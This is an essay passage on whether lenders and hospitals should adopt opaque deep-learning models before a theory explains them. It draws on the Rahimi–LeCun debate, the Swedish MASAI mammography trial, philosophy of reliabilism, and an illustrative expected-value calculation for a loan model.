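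Yann LeCun, then Facebook's director of AI research, replied the next day in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, calling the comparison insulting and wrong. He argued that inventions almost always come before the theory that explains them, because theorists have little reason to study something complicated until it matters in practice. He also thought insisting on theory had already done harm. Researchers had abandoned neural networks for more than ten years because nobody could guarantee that training would converge, even though the networks worked well in many situations. They turned to methods with proofs, which LeCun compared to looking for lost keys under a streetlight when you know you dropped them somewhere else.

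The two sides were closer than this sounds. In *An Addendum to Alchemy*, Recht (2017) explained that the speakers wanted better experiments more than theorems and weren't asking the field to slow down. They objected to researchers who try things until a benchmark score improves, and they called "because it worked" a justification of last resort.

Three reported failures show why controlled experiments matter. In two of them, changing only the order in which a program added up numbers led gradient descent to a very different solution. The third looked similar but was an ordinary bug. The software had rounded a setting of 0.999 up to 1, and the program then divided by zero. A validator who looked only at the final scores couldn't have distinguished the bug from the instability.

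Neither side, then, told banks or hospitals to wait for a theory. LeCun also doubted that simple theorems specific to neural networks would ever be found, and mentioned the three-body problem in physics, which has no general formula for its solution. If he is right, a lender that waits for such theorems will never get them. Rahimi and Recht's standard is more useful to the lender because the lender's developers can meet it now by changing one thing at a time and recording what happens.

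### Steam engines, wings and ciphers

LeCun lists the telescope, the steam engine and the aeroplane among inventions that came before their theories. James Watt patented an improved steam engine in 1769, 55 years before Sadi Carnot published the founding work of thermodynamics in 1824. Mill owners who insisted on a theory would have had to go without the engine until then.

But steam engines also killed people. Boilers on American steamboats exploded so often that Congress passed a law in 1852 requiring inspections, pressure tests and licensed engineers. Inspectors could do all of that without thermodynamics. The precedent supports adopting a poorly understood machine, but it also supports testing the machine for safety.

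The aeroplane supports Rahimi and Recht even better than it supports LeCun. In 1901, two years before their first powered flight, the Wright brothers found that published figures for lift didn't match their gliders' performance. They had little theory, but they built a small wind tunnel and measured around 200 model wings instead of simply trying aeroplanes until one flew.

LeCun's list also contains only successes. Doctors practised bloodletting for centuries without a sound theory of disease, and they were wrong about it. Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) compares cryptography before its modern theory with alchemy. People trusted the Vigenère cipher for about three centuries, largely because nobody they knew of had broken it. This precedent should worry a lender more than the others because a loan model, like a cipher but unlike a steam engine, has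 opponents, and a good record means less once someone is looking for the weakness.

### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London made the best-known argument for adopting unexplained models. London pointed out that doctors already use treatments they can't explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and researchers still can't explain why lithium stabilises mood. Patients benefited because doctors had good evidence that the drugs worked. *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, which argues that physicians should avoid straightforward uses of unexplained models, treats London's argument as the best objection to its own position.

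Medical theories have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed the theory was false. About half of drugs that reach the last stage of testing fail there, although researchers had reasons to expect each one to work. London therefore puts careful testing first, and calls it a "lethal prejudice" to choose a less accurate model because it is simpler when that brings patients no other benefit. Researchers at the Bank for International Settlements made a milder version of this case when they proposed letting some banks trade explainability for performance.

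*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviews 34 papers on whether medical AI must be explainable, and finds no consensus and no trend over the six years the papers cover. One critic it quotes rejects the comparison with lithium, a drug doctors prescribe without fully understanding how it works. The critic argues that a doctor who prescribes lithium knows what went into that decision, and can decide against it for a patient whose age or ethnicity was rare in the trials. Blackman and Veerapen reply that a doctor can make the same check for a network by comparing the patient with the people in its training data.

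Their reply works for traits that someone has recorded and thought to compare. It would not have helped at Mount Sinai, where the important difference was the make of the X-ray scanner.

*Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* makes a different objection, that medicine already demands more understanding of some tools than of others. Patients can take a drug without knowing how it works, but only specialists may operate an X-ray machine, because the operator has to control the ways it can fail. This seems right, but it requires less than a theory. A loan officer who knows that the network is unreliable on farms and on broker applications has the same kind of knowledge as a radiographer.

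*The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) defends interpretable models against the charge of "lethal prejudice". Critics in Blackman and Veerapen's review also point out that an accurate model doesn't guarantee healthier patients, since doctors respond differently to a computer's output than to their own judgement or a colleague's advice. An AUC can't show whether patients benefit, so researchers have to let doctors use the model and measure what happens to the patients.

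### The Swedish mammography trial

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or AI-supported screening. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them.

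| | Screening with AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Share of all cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer who were correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The detection rates in the first row come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, which also reports that radiologists had 44% less reading to do. The trial's main outcome was interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years if no further screening is due.

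The researchers had decided in advance that AI-supported screening would pass if they could rule out a rise of 20% or more in interval cancers. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the ordinary rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so AI narrowly passed. The trial doesn't prove that AI reduces interval cancers, because the result is consistent with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise.

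The trial gives stronger evidence that AI helps radiologists find more cancers, but it's less clear how much the women gained. With about 53,000 women in each group, screening found roughly 75 more cancers in the AI group. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, a difference of 11. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have appeared as interval cancers within two years. Doctors might have found some of them at the next screening, so AI would have brought their treatment forward. Others might never have caused harm. The position paper argues that the benefit is real because most of the extra tumours were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. This is reasonable, but the reported results don't include deaths from breast cancer, which would be the most direct test.

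The trial also tested one version of one product, Transpara 1.7, with Swedish women and with radiologists making the final decisions. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares that version with version 2.1 on past cases. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, against 87.1% for the older one, but did no better on interval cancers. A hospital that installs version 2.1 probably gets a better product, but the trial did not test that version.

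According to Lund University, many Swedish regions have already started using AI in screening. The trial's leader, Kristina Lång, called the barrier to adoption rather low because a region mainly has to connect the software to its existing systems. British results give reason for more caution. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's mammography system found more cancers than the first human reader in 115,973 past mammograms. When the researchers then ran it live at 12 sites, without letting it affect care, the new cases differed enough from the earlier ones that the researchers had to recalibrate the system's threshold.

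The Swedish researchers got their evidence without a theory of deep learning, but it took almost five years, from the first woman joining in April 2021 to the final results in January 2026. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an earlier safety analysis of the first 80,033 women, which found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but it was enough to show that detection had not fallen. A hospital that insists on trial evidence therefore also has to wait, though for results that have an expected date.

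### Whether a good record is enough

London's argument is close to reliabilism, the philosophical position that a belief is justified if a dependable process produced it, even if the believer can't explain the process. Most people, for example, trust their eyesight because it is dependable, though they can't explain how it works.

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, apply the idea to computer simulations. A simulation can take so many steps that no person could look at them all and check each one in the time available. If justification required that check, nobody could justifiably believe the result of a large simulation. They argue that scientists can get their justification from outside the calculation, and name four sources. The lender has something under each heading:

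| Source of reliability | What the lender has |
|---|---|
| Verification and validation | The held-out test, with an error rate of 12% |
| Robustness analysis | Five retrained versions, with errors from 14% to 23% in a new region |
| A history of successes and failures | Other lenders' experience, but none with this network |
| Expert knowledge | The loan officers' list of suspicious patterns |

The lender has a weaker case for relying on its model than engineers usually have for relying on a simulation. Engineers who simulate a bridge start from equations that physicists have tested for centuries, then check that the program solves them correctly. The lender's developers had no such equations for small-business lending. Durán and Formanek say that even well-grounded scientific knowledge is not enough to make a simulation reliable, and the lender has little of it.

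Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, extends the position to deep networks and argues that accuracy alone doesn't make a network reliable. The example is a network that the computer scientists Wu and Zhang trained in 2016 to tell criminals from other people by their faces. It was right about 95% of the time on more than 1,850 identity photographs. To check for overfitting, Wu and Zhang retrained it with random labels, and its accuracy fell to 48%, about chance. That check makes it less likely that the network had merely memorised the photographs, but it can't show that faces reveal criminality. Durán considers the network unreliable despite its accuracy, and compares it with Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the planets' positions well from a false picture of how they move.

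Under reliabilism, a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, but deciding what counts as the process is a long-standing difficulty. The lender's network is right about 88% of the time on borrowers like those in its test, but it could still be wrong about every restaurant. If so, a belief about a restaurant comes from a reliable process if the process is "scoring applications", but from a useless one if it is "scoring restaurants". A written operating domain helps, but the validator still has to find the groups that need separate tests.

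Koskinen argues in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI Based Science* that accounts like Durán and Formanek's don't fit easily with philosophers' accounts of how scientists depend on one another. A scientist who relies on a colleague's result can question the colleague, who is responsible for having checked it. The lender can't question its network in that way, but it can and should name a person who is responsible for the tests.

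### Evidence that links the model to the world

Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, thinks the debate has concentrated on the wrong problem. What limits our understanding is mainly "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it is about. The argument compares three deep networks that are equally opaque:

- One identifies melanoma from pictures of skin. Doctors already have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer, so link uncertainty is low.
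- Deep Patient predicts 78 conditions from hospital records. It was more accurate than competing models but had trouble with uncomplicated diabetes, possibly because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups. It may partly have been tracking doctors' decisions to order tests rather than the diseases.
- The third network guesses sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites. Given five pictures of each person, it scored 91% for men and 83% for women. Its developers took this as support for a theory about hormones before birth, but grooming and the choice of photograph could explain much of the result.

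The networks are equally opaque, so opacity can't explain why they support such different conclusions. Sullivan is writing about whether scientists can understand a phenomenon through a model, not whether a bank should approve one, but the idea applies well to both. The lender has good evidence from outside its network that weak cash flow leads to default, but no such evidence about branch codes.

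This supports adopting now, because it removes one reason for waiting. Economists can study what makes small businesses fail without any theory of deep learning, and their findings would reduce the lender's link uncertainty. The same point also supports restrictions. The face network's score was high, yet the link was so weak that nobody should use the network to draw conclusions about hormones.

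Opacity still matters more than Sullivan allows. The lender must know which pattern its network uses to know which link needs evidence. The same problem can arise in the melanoma case, even though doctors have studied moles. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin network that relied on surgeons' ink, and research on moles could not support that network's predictions. Sullivan suggests catching such problems with maps of the important pixels, but these maps have failed in tests on shortcuts that nobody suspected.

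The lender also cannot link its outside evidence to particular parts of the network. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (Duede, 2023) finds no general reason to believe that the units and weights between a network's inputs and outputs represent individual aspects of the world. The lender therefore has to test whether the network as a whole responds to cash flow as economists would expect.

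### Reasons to wait or to restrict use

The comparison with medicines is weakest on stability. A drug stays the same after its trial, and human biology changes slowly. One critic in Blackman and Veerapen's review notes that a model can do much worse in another hospital in the same city. The critic's example is a network for diabetic eye disease that had outperformed specialists during development. At a hospital in Thailand, it couldn't grade many pictures because the lighting was poor.

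Blackman and Veerapen answer that such failures come from the quality of the algorithm and its training data, and that explaining each output wouldn't prevent them. They're right about explanations, since no account of the network's reasoning would have improved the lighting. But the objection still counts against approving a model once and leaving it alone, as regulators do with most drugs. A lender that accepts London's argument must also accept more frequent testing than a drug company does.

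A network also repeats its mistakes more uniformly than a group of people does. Suppose one of a lender's 50 loan officers distrusts restaurants. If the officers share applications evenly, that officer sees about 2% of the restaurant owners who apply. A network that has learned to refuse restaurants will refuse all of them, and if other lenders buy the same network, the owners will have nowhere else to borrow. But a lender can find and correct a fault in one network more easily than it can change the habits of 50 people, and the correction applies to every later decision. Whether uniformity does more harm than good depends largely on how quickly the lender notices the fault.

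Some mistakes can't be corrected afterwards. The lender can offer a loan to a business it wrongly refused last month, unless the business has closed, but a hospital can't treat a patient who died because a model missed a cancer. This is a reason to start with uses in which a person makes the decision or can reverse it. Blackman and Veerapen complain that many arguments for explainability treat every unexplained model as though it decided alone. They find the case against autonomous black boxes compelling, but not the case against black boxes that advise a doctor.

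The remaining argument is about fairness, and a trial cannot settle it. *"Just" accuracy* accepts much of what London says about medical uncertainty but argues that fair procedure requires explanations when AI allocates medical resources. A patient who takes lithium to get better may not mind that nobody knows how it works, but a patient who loses a scarce treatment to someone else may be owed a reason, even if the model that ranked them is very accurate. Lending is closer to the second case. American law requires lenders to give specific reasons, which is easier with the kind of readable model that Rudin recommends.

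### The lender's calculation

None of these arguments settles the matter for every use, but a lender can put its own figures on them. Suppose the network would earn $2 million a year more than the lender's readable model, and that a hidden fault, if there is one, would cost $15 million in the first year. These figures are invented. If p is the chance of a fault, the expected gain in the first year, in millions of dollars, is:

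2 − 15p

The expected gain is positive if p is less than 2/15, or about 13%. If caps on lending and close monitoring would limit the loss to $4 million, the expected gain becomes 2 − 4p, which is positive if p is less than 50%.

If the cost of the controls reduced the yearly gain to $1.6 million, the limit would be 40%, still three times the limit without them.

Estimating p is the hard part, because no theory supplies it. The validator could estimate it from the lender's past models. If 20 earlier models passed similar tests and three of them later turned out to have a serious fault, the estimate is 15%, but with so few models the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 38%. The lender can't tell whether to go ahead without controls, because 13% is inside that range, but it can tell with controls, because the whole range is below 40%. Limiting the loss is therefore more useful to this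 lender than a somewhat better estimate of the risk.

The answer also depends on how much more the network earns than the readable model. If the difference were only $200,000 a year, adopting the network without controls would pay only if p were below 1.3%. A lender in that position should keep the readable model.

### How long a theory is worth waiting for

Suppose a future theory would tell the lender for certain whether its network has the fault. Suppose also that a fault would appear in the first year of use, after which the lender would return to its readable model. If the network is sound, each year of waiting costs the lender $2 million. If it is faulty, waiting saves $13 million, which is the $15 million loss minus the $2 million that the network would have earned that year. Waiting is better than adopting now if:

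(1 − p) × 2 × years of waiting < p × (loss − 2)

| Chance of a fault | Longest worthwhile wait, loss of $15 million | Longest worthwhile wait, loss of $4 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 months | 6 weeks |
| 40% | 4 years and 4 months | 8 months |

For simplicity, the last column leaves out the cost of the controls.

These figures are the most favourable to waiting, because they assume a theory that reveals every fault. If it revealed only half of them, each wait in the table would be half as long. If it explained why networks generalise on average but couldn't reveal that this network relies on branch codes, the lender would make the same decision with or without it, and so would gain nothing by waiting. Even optimistic theorists talk about answering their main open questions over the next decade, which is longer than any wait in the table.

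The same inequality can justify waiting for a test. Scoring 2,000 old loans from another region might take a few weeks, and it can show that a network relies on branch codes. With a 10% chance of a fault and a possible loss of $15 million, a test that found half of all faults would justify a delay of about four months. By its own figures, a lender that skips such a test to start earning sooner should expect to lose more than it gains.

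### Losses that the calculation misses

The calculation compares averages, so a lender that relies on it may take a gamble it shouldn't. With a 10% chance of losing $15 million, the expected gain in the first year is still $500,000. But if the lender has only $10 million of capital, that loss would bankrupt it, and it would miss the gains from later good years.

A loss with no known upper limit is worse. If there is also a 1-in-1,000 chance that the network fails in a way that costs $5 billion, that alone adds $5 million to the expected cost, more than twice the yearly gain. The lender's 20,000 test loans provide almost no evidence about whether the chance is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, because the fault would be in the network as a whole, and the lender has only one network. Whether the network is worth using then depends on a probability that nobody can estimate. The lender should either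 cap the loss, for instance with a fixed limit on total lending, or not use the network. A cap may not be possible for a system that could kill many people at once.

The lender's figures also leave out what other people lose. Suppose the fault causes the network to refuse 300 sound businesses and each loses $50,000 as a result, for a total of $15 million. A cap on lending doesn't reduce this loss, because these businesses never get a loan. With the controls in place, the yearly gain is $1.6 million, and a fault loses the lender $4 million and everyone together $19 million. The lender, counting only its own money, would adopt the network if the chance of a fault were below 40%, but adoption is a net benefit overall only if that chance is below about 8%.

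Regulators have to deal with that gap, since the lender has little reason to. They could require the small random loans that reveal wrongful refusals, or make the lender compensate the businesses it wrongly turns away. Compensation would make the lender include the missing $15 million in its own calculation.
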